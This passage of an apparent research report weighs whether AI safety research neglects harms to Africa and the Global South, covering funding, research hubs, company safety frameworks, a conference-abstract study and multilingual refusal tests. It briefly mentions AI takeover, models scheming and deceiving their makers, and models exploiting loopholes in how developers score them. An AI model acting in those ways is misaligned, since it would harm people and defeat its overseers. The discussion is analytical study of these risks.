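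Public education has gone best. The Global Center planned a free online course for 200 people and raised the intake to more than 1,000 because so many applied. But the need is far larger. The Global Center also helped run a national survey of 3,095 South Africans, and about two thirds of them had a very limited grasp of what "AI" means.

Segun and colleagues wanted the early warning system to catch deepfakes and coordinated disinformation as they spread. The Council asked the Commission to add AI tools to the African Union's existing early warning system, but for mapping and predicting conflict. More work is under way on languages. iAfrica's *Namibia Opens National AI Institute* lists a new Namibian centre for datasets, a hub run by the African research network Masakhane, and 26 projects funded through a programme called LINGUA Africa. These efforts mostly address the shortage of training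 data rather than the shortage of safety benchmarks. The AfriHate hate-speech dataset is closer to what Segun and colleagues proposed.

There is no sign of the annual forum, although the African Union's strategy called in 2024 for a yearly safety conference. The April communiqué instead asks the Commission for periodic reports on AI. The African Centre for Technology Studies plans its own yearly safety conference, according to Science Africa's *ACTS Launches AI Institute to Lead Responsible Innovation*, and Eswatini's centre plans a summit for July 2027. Kenya is working with other countries on a safety declaration that focuses on children, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). Universities and charities have started the work they could do alone, but the parts that need governments to spend money or accept limits have mostly stalled.

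### Where the users are

The complaint that researchers neglect most people's harms is stronger if most people are exposed to AI. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the report's newest edition, puts weekly users of the leading AI systems at 700 million, a total that has grown since. In some countries over half the population uses them, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the rate is below 10%.

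Low rates of use in large populations can still mean many users. If only 2% of Sub-Saharan Africa's roughly 1.2 billion people used these systems every week, that would be 24 million people, or 3.4% of the 700 million users. Even on this cautious assumption, the region's share of users would be more than twice its 1.3% share of the AI papers whose region is known. If 8% did, its share of users would be about 14%.

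The second Global Index reports that 53% of the world's people have used generative AI. That is over four billion people, six times the weekly total, so the figure either includes anyone who has ever tried a tool or is too high. If it is right, most people who have tried AI live in Africa, Asia or Latin America, because Europe, North America and Oceania have about 14% of the world's population.

Chatbot use also understates exposure to many of the harms on the African list, because people with little access to AI can be harmed by others' use of it. A protester whom police identify with a camera, a voter who hears a faked recording and a call-centre worker who loses her job may never have used a chatbot. For chatbot harms such as bad medical advice, however, the number of users is the right measure, and a researcher who studies mainly American users is studying a group with high exposure.

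### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some people who hold this view also argue that warnings about human extinction draw attention and money away from harms that are already happening. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors made this argument in 2023, in a well-known reply to an open letter that asked laboratories to pause training of the largest models. They wrote that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

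Segun and colleagues make a milder claim. They fear that powerful states' focus on the technical side of safety could lead governments to overlook social and economic harms, to which Africa is more vulnerable. They don't ask anyone to stop work on extreme risks. The Global Center similarly found in its second index that much of the new governance of AI safety deals with technical safeguards, while only 49 of 135 countries have a framework on AI-enabled misinformation and violence. But the index describes policy at one point in time, so it doesn't show that the technical work replaced anything else.

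The claim that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from present harms has had one good test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people, who read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. People were more concerned about present harms throughout. The experiments tested the public, and funders or ministers may react differently because their budgets and agendas are limited.

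The claim about money depends on whether both kinds of work draw on the same funds, and for the most part they seem not to. The American foundation that dominates funding for narrow safety research is not among the main backers of the Global Center, whose large projects depend on Canada's development research agency and the British foreign ministry. If a grant for research on loss of control had not been made, the money would probably not have gone to Cape Town. Britain is a possible exception, since it funds both the Cape Town hub and its own much richer AI Security Institute. Competition for researchers' time may matter more, because a student who joins one field is lost to the other. Even so, Silva and Oduro found about twice as many ethics papers as narrow safety papers at leading conferences, so ethics has hardly been crowded out there.

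### Which links have evidence behind them

People who hold this view mostly assume the first step in their argument, that researchers ask about harms they know. They can show that few African institutions take part in safety research, but this doesn't establish that outsiders overlook African harms. The Google team that studied fairness in India is a counterexample, though one of its members, Sambasivan, had worked in India. A proper test has to compare what researchers in different places study.

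The second link, from known harms to categories, has better support. When Indonesian and Arab researchers wrote their own safety tests, they added categories that translated tests lacked, such as regional separatism and contested local history. But every harm in the African agenda fits into a scheme that an international panel led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio drew up. The broad categories already exist, but they lack detail, such as caste under bias or mobile money under fraud.

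The shortage of benchmarks is well documented for languages. A study cited by Capital FM found that major AI models support only 42 of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages, and only four of them consistently. But a lack of benchmarks explains the neglect of only some of the harms on the African list. Researchers can write prompts that ask a model for hate speech or a scam, but prompts can't measure police surveillance, lost outsourcing contracts or dependence on a foreign cloud company. Studying those harms requires fieldwork, labour statistics and access to government records, so more benchmarks would not make them less neglected.

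Evidence on whether benchmarks influence training is mixed. The developers of Jais 2 based training examples on an Arabic safety test's list of harms, as the chain predicts. The effect is harder to see among the biggest companies. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) finds that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but few do so for responsible AI benchmarks. Companies may run such tests privately. But if they give little weight to existing English ones, a new one in Hausa is unlikely to change their models by itself.

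The argument is weakest in its step from benchmarks to policy thresholds. Companies' thresholds mostly concern catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and the companies probably chose those risks for their severity and then looked for tests to match. If so, policy determines the benchmarks, and a good test of election disinformation in Kenya would not lead companies to set a threshold for it. People who hold this view would need to persuade companies and governments that such harms are severe enough to need thresholds.

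The last step in this argument, that nobody measures a harm without a category, is too strong, because people also record harms case by case. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and misuse, logged 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Trust Lab researchers identified 17 major coordinated disinformation campaigns in Kenya in 2025. OpenAI found the Ghanaian election accounts by monitoring its own users, and Anthropic removed the account of someone using its model to produce Kenyan political content in bulk.

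These discoveries also support the complaint about dependence. In both company cases, a foreign firm found the misuse of its own product and decided how much to publish. Days after Anthropic published its report, Kenya signed a declaration with the company on responsible AI cooperation. According to *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026), the declaration covers safety and evaluation but has no funding or timetable. When Kenya votes in August 2027, its election officials will still rely largely on what the makers of commercial chatbots choose to tell them about campaign material made with those chatbots.

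## The view that location matters little because the gravest risks are shared

Many safety researchers, and some of their main funders, worry less about where the research happens. They think the worst things AI could do would hurt people everywhere, so research that prevents them protects a farmer in Malawi as much as the researcher's neighbours in Berkeley. They can accept that fraud in Ghana and police surveillance in Uganda are real harms and still think that where a paper on engineered pandemics was written has little effect on whom it helps.

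### The case from shared catastrophe

The argument starts from the fact that a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the most capable models. A dangerous flaw in one of those models exists wherever people use it. When a company fixes a model that runs on its own servers, users in every country get the fix at once, without paying for it.

The gravest dangers also cross borders. A pathogen released in one country would spread to others, and a large cyberattack could disrupt banks and hospitals on several continents if they used the same software. In September 2024 scientists met in Venice for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* warns that loss of control or malicious use could have "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity". According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic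 Risks* (2024), the participants included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the governance scholar Xue Lan. Yao and Xue work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so the view has prominent supporters in China as well as the West.

A public good is something that people can use without paying and without leaving less for anyone else. A country that pays for one gets only part of the benefit, so countries tend to spend too little on them. On this reasoning, it is lucky that a few rich countries pay for research on shared dangers at all, and it makes sense for poorer countries to assign their few researchers to problems that nobody else will solve for them.

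The main American funder of safety research, Coefficient Giving, chooses its priorities by the size of the possible disaster. In *A personal letter on transformative AI*, Rosenfeld (2026), who helps run its work on global catastrophic risks, writes that his team focuses mostly on "risks that could kill billions of people" or do comparable damage. He names engineered pandemics, extreme concentration of power, and AI systems that take over. He thinks the world will probably avoid all of these, but that the danger is still likely greater than any other problem. He admits that few economists or policymakers take seriously the idea that AI could transform civilisation within a few years.

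A rough calculation shows why this reasoning could appeal outside rich countries. Africa has about 19% of the world's people, so if an engineered pandemic killed a billion people in proportion to population, about 190 million would be African. Research that lowered the chance of such a pandemic by 0.1 percentage points would save 190,000 African lives on average. A health minister who counted only African lives would want someone to do that research, whether in London or Lagos. But the death toll and the reduction in risk are invented, and nobody knows how to check the reduction.

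The British government has defended a similar priority. When it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute would concentrate on "the most serious risks posed by the technology", such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and leave bias and freedom of speech to other programmes in his department. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said he was "deeply concerned" by the omission of bias, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle's division of labour makes sense for a government with several AI programmes, but a country with one small team, or none, has no other programme to take over the work on bias.

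### The case for working in the same few cities

People who hold this view also have practical reasons to keep researchers together, near the AI companies and their computing power. *I think that San Diego would be an excellent hub for EAs*, a forum post for effective altruists, whose movement has supplied much of the field's money and staff, concedes that the AI companies would not follow safety researchers to a new city. The writer thinks working closely with those companies is very important.

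Research on inventors supports the idea that people produce more when they work near others in their field. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, followed 109,846 inventors in the United States. Those who moved to a city with many others in their field then produced more and better patents. In the working-paper version, Moretti (2019) estimated that spreading inventors evenly across American cities would cut the country's patents by about 11%, because inventors in large clusters would lose more than those in small clusters would gain.

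An 11% loss is modest for such an extreme change. The estimate is also based on relocating a fixed set of inventors, so it leaves out people who would have joined the field if there had been jobs near them. If safety research worked like patenting, an evenly spread field could make up the loss with about 12% more researchers of the same quality.

In *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2023) analysed 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications, and found that teams whose members worked far apart were less likely to make breakthroughs. That is a reason to doubt that a lone researcher in Nairobi can do her best work with a Berkeley team over video, but it is not an argument against basing a whole team in Nairobi.

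Safety researchers have debated whether to open more hubs, which are shared offices for researchers, new organisations and courses. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* argues that people in mid-career often can't uproot their families for a job in California or London, and that too much concentration leads to groupthink. British and Californian researchers already have different priorities, and according to the post, the resulting arguments have improved both groups' work. The post also gives arguments against new hubs. They cost money, and the people able to set one up have other valuable things to do. A hub needs researchers to fill it, but a city may need a hub to attract them. A hub could also do net harm by keeping people from moving to the main centres, if the benefits of concentration are large enough. The post doesn't estimate those benefits, and its examples of cities without a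 hub are all in the United States and Canada.

In *AI Safety Hub Free Agency*, the founder of a hub in Lisbon reports finding seven AI safety communities in Africa on a public map, fewer than in the Netherlands, and two in the Arabic-speaking world. He writes that many people never enter the field because they lack the money to move or "a strong enough passport". He proposes sending experienced founders abroad for three to six months, each to start a hub that a local person would own. A sceptical commenter replied that a hub depends on local knowledge and contacts, and that veterans could give advice from where they are. Visas would also limit the visiting founders. Cairo is one of the candidate cities, but Egypt lets most foreigners stay only 15 days.

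*Where would we set up the next EA hubs* raises the same concern about visas, but it also favours places whose working hours overlap with those of London or California. That counts against East Asia and Australia much more than against Africa, where local time is within a few hours of London's.

This part of the case is hard to reconcile with the rest. If researchers do much better work in Berkeley than in Buenos Aires, location greatly affects how much safety research the world gets, even if everyone benefits equally from the results. Concentration also makes a shared mistake more harmful, because if nearly everyone who studies a global danger lives in the same few cities and overlooks the same thing, the whole world is exposed.

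### Global South authors who share the priority

Some writers from Africa agree that catastrophic risk deserves priority, but they think it gives their countries more reason to take part. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, urge governments to prepare for systems that match or exceed people at economically valuable work. They argue that a general concern about AI won't be enough, and describe six ways in which such systems could harm poorer countries:

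- Companies could automate work that they now send abroad, so that countries lose the advantage of cheap labour.
- Wars could become deadlier as outside powers supply new weapons, as several already stand accused of doing in Sudan.
- Autocrats could rely on machines that, unlike soldiers, are unlikely to refuse orders or stage a coup.
- Systems could manipulate people more easily where trust in AI is high and schooling is limited.
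- Western values built into the models could push other cultures further to the margins.
- Misaligned systems could kill very many people, and possibly everyone.

The last danger is what Rosenfeld calls AI takeover. In the other five, a powerful system combines with an existing weakness, and the outcome depends heavily on the country. The evidence is thinnest for manipulation, where Abungu and colleagues rely partly on studies of who believes false information.

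They doubt that governments could protect their citizens once such systems exist, because users can get around a national block with a virtual private network and the data centres may be in another country. So they want governments to act while companies are still developing the systems, by appointing expert study groups and forming coalitions to press the companies and Western states. To do either, a government needs advisers who understand the technology, which is one reason to have researchers in the country.

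African governments have mostly chosen other priorities. Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* notes that the declaration from the 2025 AI summit in Kigali emphasised development more than systemic risk. Wiaterek and Perlo's *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries* objects both to treating safety as a trade-off against development and to leaving it to the countries that build the most advanced models.

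In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) conclude that Africa is unlikely to produce new kinds of misalignment and more likely to expose known kinds, because models there encounter languages and conditions that their training barely covered. They divide the causes of misalignment into the training procedure, the model's design and the data. The first two are the same everywhere, so a model that learns to exploit loopholes in how its developers score it will do so "whether deployed in Lagos or London". African data differ, but Ireri and colleagues regard them as part of a single human distribution, so a model that handles them badly shows an ordinary failure to generalise.

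This argument is theoretical, but it supports much of the shared-risk view. If it is right, a fix developed in London for loophole-seeking would help people in Lagos. It is also a reason to test models in Lagos, where a flaw that stays hidden in English-language tests might appear first.

### Unequal damage and unequal defences

A danger that threatens every country can still do far more damage in some than in others. In their safety policies, Anthropic and OpenAI set the economic threshold for catastrophe at hundreds of billions of dollars. Ireri and colleagues instead propose 5% of a country's annual GDP. The table applies both thresholds to three countries.

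| Country | GDP | 5% of GDP | A $200 billion loss as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | $180 billion | 6% |
| Kenya | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | about 150% |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | $41 million | about 24,000% |

Britain could cover most of a $200 billion loss from its reserves and borrow the rest. Kenya, with about $10 billion in reserves, would probably need a bailout lasting decades. The companies' threshold is close to 5% of GDP for a country of Britain's size, but a $10 billion disaster confined to Kenya would cost nearly 8% of Kenya's GDP and still fall far below the threshold. Under the same policies, thousands of deaths also count as a catastrophe, whether the people killed are Kenyan or British.

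Defences also differ between places. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, against the 4.45 the World Health Organization considers necessary. Ireri and colleagues compare the problem to the organisation's malaria campaign, which began in 1955 and used much the same method everywhere. The campaign eliminated the disease in many regions but failed in Africa, where health services were too weak to treat existing cases. An AI safeguard that relies on a person to step in could fail similarly when the power or the internet goes down. This could soon matter, because the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan in January 2026 to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

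Someone who holds the shared-risk view can reasonably reply that if Kenya is less able to cope with a pandemic than Britain, it gains more from a model that refuses to help anyone make a pathogen. Poor countries with weaker defences benefit more from prevention at the source, wherever the researchers are.

That reply depends on repairs reaching every user, which is the weakest of the view's factual premises. Companies can't recall open-weight models once people have downloaded them, and anyone with the technical skill can remove the safeguards, as Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026) notes in its summary of the latest International AI Safety Report. Repairs made in English may also fail to carry over to other languages. *Will AI resilience protect developing nations* raises the concern that a company with a rich-country outlook could inadvertently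 release a model that insurgents in a conflict zone then exploit.

Local knowledge matters more for some dangers than for others. The biology of a pathogen is the same everywhere, so a specialist in Boston can test whether a model explains it. Testing whether a model can write effective incitement for a particular conflict requires someone who knows the local grievances and rumours. Where few people use the internet, that incitement might spread by radio or text message, which a study of chatbot users would miss. Ireri and colleagues suggest having AI experts, who may be abroad, estimate what a model can do, and African specialists in health, biosecurity and conflict estimate what would follow.

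Local knowledge may matter most for studying seizures of power. Rosenfeld's team counts extreme concentration of power among the gravest risks. *AI-enabled coups will happen first in developing countries* predicts that small groups will first use advanced AI to take lasting control in countries that use the technology but don't build it. If that forecast is right, people studying the first cases will need colleagues who know those countries.

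### Present harm against possible harm

Evidence can settle how many companies build the leading models, whether a fix reaches a user in Nairobi, and how much researchers gain from working in the same place. The chance of a global catastrophe is also a matter of fact, but there is no past record from which to measure it, so even careful estimates rest largely on judgment. How much weight to give a small chance of billions of deaths, compared with harm people are suffering now, is a question of values.

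People who start from present harm define the field differently. At an event Brookings (2025) held that February, a speaker discussing the Pacific islands said, "We say AI safety is about controlling present damage." The speaker was objecting to the water and energy that data centres use while the islands face rising seas. AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group, takes a middle position, accepting that long-term risks are serious but rejecting artificial general intelligence as the sole focus.

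The two kinds of research mostly draw on different funds, so the choice between them is sharpest for a student picking a subject or a government with one small budget. People outside the West also care about the distant future. Abungu and colleagues point out that many communities in the Global South have traditions of care for future generations, and that human extinction would violate those traditions.

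## The view that the definition of safety, not geography, selects the harms

Some people think that a field's definition of safety determines which harms its members study, wherever they live. A graduate who joins the AI safety field in Nairobi will learn much the same list of dangers as one who joins in Berkeley, including models that deceive their makers and models that help people build weapons. If neither goes on to study software that discriminates against job applicants, the reason may be that their field classifies that subject as ethics rather than safety. If this view is right, moving safety research to Africa would do little to change which harms it studies unless the definition changed too.

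The most detailed evidence comes from *Whose Safety?*, the study of conference abstracts by Mírian Silva, who works in Brazil, and Serena Oduro of Data & Society, a research institute in New York. They build on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as representative of all humanity. Silva and Oduro suspected that AI safety repeats this error, and they stated which results would count against them, such as research on race increasing alongside safety research at the general AI conferences.

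### What the abstracts contain

Silva and Oduro collected the papers accepted from 2020 to 2025 by four machine learning conferences, three language processing conferences and three ethics conferences. After dropping 54 papers without a usable abstract, they had 69,290. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to put it in one of four classes: safety in the narrow sense, ethics, reliability and explainability, or everything else. They then used a longer prompt to check whether safety or ethics was at least a joint goal of each paper, and to record its topic, methods and treatment of harm.

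| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Share of all accepted papers, 2020 | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| Share of all accepted papers, 2025 | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Mention race | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 | 1.8% |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
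| Draw on deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |

Safety overtook ethics in 2025, by 1,282 papers to 1,213, but that lead is within the likely error of the classification. At the seven machine-learning and language conferences, safety led by 1,255 to 836, a gap that classification errors are unlikely to explain. Ethics research output almost quadrupled over the period, while safety's grew 38-fold.

The share of safety papers that mention harm to people barely changed during this growth, from 10.6% in the first three years to 11.3% in the last three. It varies by topic, from 2% for interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) to 22% for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 46% for audits by outsiders.

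Eight safety papers mention race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset. Silva and Oduro found no safety papers that name Black communities. There would be about 40 if safety papers named them as often as ethics papers do. Even among ethics papers, fewer than one in fifty names Black communities.

Only 28 safety papers are mainly about the catastrophic risks that the field is best known for. Fourteen cover scheming and deception by models, 11 cover tests for dangerous capabilities, two cover control (limiting the damage an untrustworthy model could do) and one covers biological risk. Interpretability, red-teaming and training models to behave as intended account for 72% of all safety papers. Many people work on these subjects because they expect the work to help prevent a catastrophe, and companies publish much of their research on weapons and scheming outside conferences, so the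 count of 28 understates interest in catastrophic risks. But anyone who defends the field's priorities on the grounds that catastrophes would affect everyone has to explain how the rest of its research helps to prevent them.

"Global South and decolonial perspectives" is the main topic of 42 ethics papers, or 1%. Each paper has only one main topic, and a study of caste bias in a Hindi chatbot would probably go under social bias, so 42 is too low a count of research on poorer countries. This labelling is a less convincing explanation for the small numbers of papers on surveillance and policing (27), labour and data work (58), and environmental and societal impact (33). All three subjects are on Segun and colleagues' list of African harms, and together they account for under 3% of ethics papers. Ethics researchers count these harms as part of their own field, so the definition of safety can't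 explain why they have written so little about them at these conferences.

### What the design can show

Some of the difference between the two columns comes from the sorting rules. A paper on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless it treats the bias mainly as a safety problem in advanced models, so a study that finds a chatbot stereotyping Black users will usually land in the ethics column. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and offer three measures that they regard as independent of the sorting, but only two are. They had the model record separately which vocabulary each abstract uses for racial harm, and only 3 of the 254 papers that focus on race use safety terms. They also found that 55% of the 254 appeared at the three ethics conferences, which publish 2.5% of all the papers. The third measure, a count of safety papers that mention race, depends on the sorting because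 it covers only the papers that the rules left in the safety class.

The coding instructions behind the 11.3% figure exclude catastrophic risk and generic "harmful content" from harm to people, so an abstract about a pandemic that could kill millions would not count. The figure shows that safety researchers seldom write about identifiable groups, not that they ignore people.

Silva and Oduro read only titles and abstracts, so they would miss even a three-page discussion of dialect if the abstract didn't mention it. They also left out workshops, the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, and the secondary volumes of the language conferences. Researchers often publish test sets there, so the study probably misses some of the safety work on languages other than English.

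The checks on the labels were reasonable overall. A second language model agreed with 98% of the decisions to keep or drop a paper, but its agreement on whether safety or ethics was a real goal of the paper was only moderate after correcting for chance. One of the two researchers then judged 131 cases where the models disagreed and sided with the study's labels in 73% of them. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed. The review also found four papers naming Black communities that the study had missed, so the study's counts of such papers are minimums.

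Silva and Oduro did not record authors' countries, which is their study's largest gap on the question of geography. They can show that safety and ethics researchers write about different harms. To show that the definition of safety matters more than place, they would also have to compare safety researchers in, for example, India and the United States.

They conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. But they didn't measure severity. Their ethics class also includes 949 papers on privacy, its largest topic, and 190 on copyright, consent and the origin of data, and plenty of wealthy white people suffer those harms. The evidence fits a simpler reading at least as well, which is that safety researchers leave out harms that build up through many small events, whoever suffers them, and that poor or marginalised people suffer more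 of those harms.

### How separate the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller's study of co-authorship used a broader definition of safety than Silva and Oduro's, and this affected which papers counted as safety research. Among the 4,317 papers that appear in both studies, Silva and Oduro agreed with 81.1% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27.3% of their safety labels. They classified most of the other papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled safety as reliability or general machine learning.

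Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers by keywords, and only 609 of them (9.5%) contained both safety and ethics terms. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random, so the two fields are moderately separated.

They also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. The figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from the general pattern of co-authorship, in which a few authors are very prolific, rather than from the divide. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record, but a single paper with both safety and ethics keywords was enough to count as mixed.

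The separation between safety and ethics research could matter most where safety tools cause the harm, as toxicity filters and alignment training do to speakers of African American English. According to Silva and Oduro, the researchers who documented this harm framed all of their work as ethics. But four of the six conferences where the work appeared were general AI or language conferences where safety researchers also publish, so the engineers who could repair the filters had a fair chance of seeing the results. Roytburg and Miller suggest a benchmark that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats groups fairly.

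### Which harms companies' frameworks cover

A company's safety framework is a published policy on which dangers it will test for and what it will do if a model becomes capable of causing them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. The table shows how many risks METR lists for each company.

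| Risk | Frameworks that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks or malware | 11 |
| Automated AI research, autonomous systems or loss of control | 8 |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 (Google DeepMind, NVIDIA) |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 (Cohere, NVIDIA) |
| Child sexual exploitation | 1 (Cohere) |

None of the twelve frameworks lists police surveillance, lost jobs or poor performance in particular languages. According to Silva and Oduro, discrimination at scale triggers a mandatory review by an ethics committee under NVIDIA's framework.

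Company safety frameworks are the best evidence that the definition matters more than location. G42, the Abu Dhabi company that backs the Jais models, lists biological threats and hacking. Naver, a South Korean company, lists loss of control and misuse such as biochemical weapons. Both lists resemble those of Californian companies, and the two companies that include discrimination are Canadian and American. But two companies are a small sample, and G42 and Naver may have taken their definition of safety from California. Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, published the first framework in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul the following May to write their own.

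OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the reasoning behind such a list. OpenAI tracks a risk most closely only if it meets five conditions:

1. Someone can describe a plausible path from the model to the harm.
2. Tests can measure the relevant capability.
3. The harm would be severe, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. The harm is new, in that nobody could have caused it in that way, at that scale or for that cost with the tools of 2021.
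5. The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly undo it.

Hiring software that rejects qualified women at thousands of firms would probably fail the last two conditions, because employers discriminated long before AI, the damage builds up slowly, and courts can order remedies. A mobile-money scam in Ghana would fail on novelty and almost certainly on severity. The conditions don't mention race or nationality, and they exclude slow harms in both Ohio and Accra.

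The companies' own procedures are unlikely to add harms that are missing from the lists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored most companies' policies near zero on looking for risks that the companies had not already identified.

### Would a wider definition help?

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that the field has let one concern, human extinction, represent all of AI safety. They think this drives away people who work on safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and makes those who doubt the extinction argument resist safety measures in general. They want researchers to see AI safety as a continuation of the engineering that made aircraft and medicines safer, but they don't want less work on existential risk.

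"AI Safety for Everyone" argues that the field is already broad, based on a full reading of 383 papers. These came from a November 2023 search of two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research and from the citations of 11 influential papers. The review sorts the risks into eight types. The most common is noisy or unusual data, followed by lack of monitoring. The least common is undesirable behaviour, which includes the few papers on existential risk.

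That result is partly due to the search terms. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers on AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a search for "robust" will return many papers on noisy data. The search also predates most of the growth in narrow safety research that Silva and Oduro measured.

Their broader field would still leave out many of the harms that African writers describe. Most of the eight types are malfunctions, and a facial-recognition camera that correctly identifies a protester has not malfunctioned. The review also excluded papers tied to a very particular application unless they held lessons for AI safety in general, so it could have excluded a study of one chatbot for Kenyan farmers. A wider definition would help with these harms only if it included damage done by systems that work as intended.

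### The division-of-labour reply

Safety researchers can reply that nobody has to study everything, and that each group does better work by specialising, with ethics researchers covering discrimination, privacy and labour and safety researchers covering weapons and loss of control. The two groups' skills do differ. Roytburg and Miller report that engineers commonly complain that calls for justice or inclusivity are hard to turn into changes to a model. Companies make a similar argument about their own policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to the company's usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves less severe risks to Google's other practices.

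The reply that ethics research covers the harms safety leaves out holds up fairly well, because ethics researchers kept their share of conference papers while safety research grew. But some harms get little attention from either field. This division leaves surveillance and labour to ethics researchers, who rarely study them.

The division of money is harder to judge, because nobody appears to have added up what each field receives. The British government's institute offers a partial test. In 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, as The Independent reported. In 2025 the government dropped bias from the institute's work, though its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had always been on security, according to Fortune (2025). The new remit isn't limited to catastrophes, since it still includes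 fraud and child sexual abuse, as Kyle told Parliament. It covers harms that criminals cause but no longer those that an employer or a government agency might cause. Unless the programmes that took over bias received sums comparable to the institute's budget, the government divided the work without dividing the money.

Not all funders divide the subject this way. Schmidt Sciences backs the British institute's research on keeping AI under control and also funded much of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's work.

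The reply is weakest on policy attention. Company frameworks helped shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, so a list that companies wrote for themselves has influenced binding law. The main global text on AI ethics, a UNESCO recommendation, is not binding. The EU's act is an exception, because it also regulates software used in hiring, credit and policing. The first International AI Safety Report has a section on bias, so Roytburg and Miller go too far in claiming that it largely neglected the subject.

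Companies also treat harms unequally. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared set conditions for halting a release. OpenAI found the Ghanaian election accounts by monitoring its users, so its safety work outside its framework does catch real harms. But OpenAI commits to holding back a model until the safeguards are good enough only for risks its framework covers.

Laws can also change which harms a company lists as safety risks. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk because it didn't meet the five conditions, and said that many of the problems needed solutions across society. In May 2026 it published a separate framework explaining how it meets Californian and European rules, and this framework covers harmful manipulation (OpenAI, 2026). The rules probably brought back a harm that the company's own criteria had excluded. Lawmakers in Sacramento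 or Brussels could do the same for discrimination, but Kenya has much less power to change what an American company counts as a safety risk.

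## Do safety results found in English hold in other languages?

The view that the most serious risks are shared assumes that a model trained in English to refuse harmful requests will also refuse them in Hausa or Bengali. If it does, English-centred research protects everyone, but if refusals weaken in other languages, speakers of those languages benefit less from the research than English speakers do.

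Recent tests suggest that the answer depends on the model. On one well-known translated test, most large models from 2025 and early 2026 give harmful answers about as rarely in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese as in languages with far more digital text. Small models and the filters that companies place around models still often do worse outside English.

### How much safety research covers other languages

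*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers on language model safety. They were published from 2020 to 2024 in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing. English-only papers outnumbered the rest by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024 (118 to 35). Chinese came second, studied about a tenth as often as English.

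Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never name the language they study. Someone who reads that a training method halved a model's harmful answers will probably assume this holds in any language, when the researchers showed it only for English.

The review probably overstates the imbalance a little. Yong and colleagues searched abstracts for "safe" and "safety", so they missed work on hate speech in other languages that doesn't use those words. They also left out the general machine-learning conferences, one of which published MultiJail, among the best-known multilingual safety tests. Neither omission is likely to explain why English's lead grew so much in four years.

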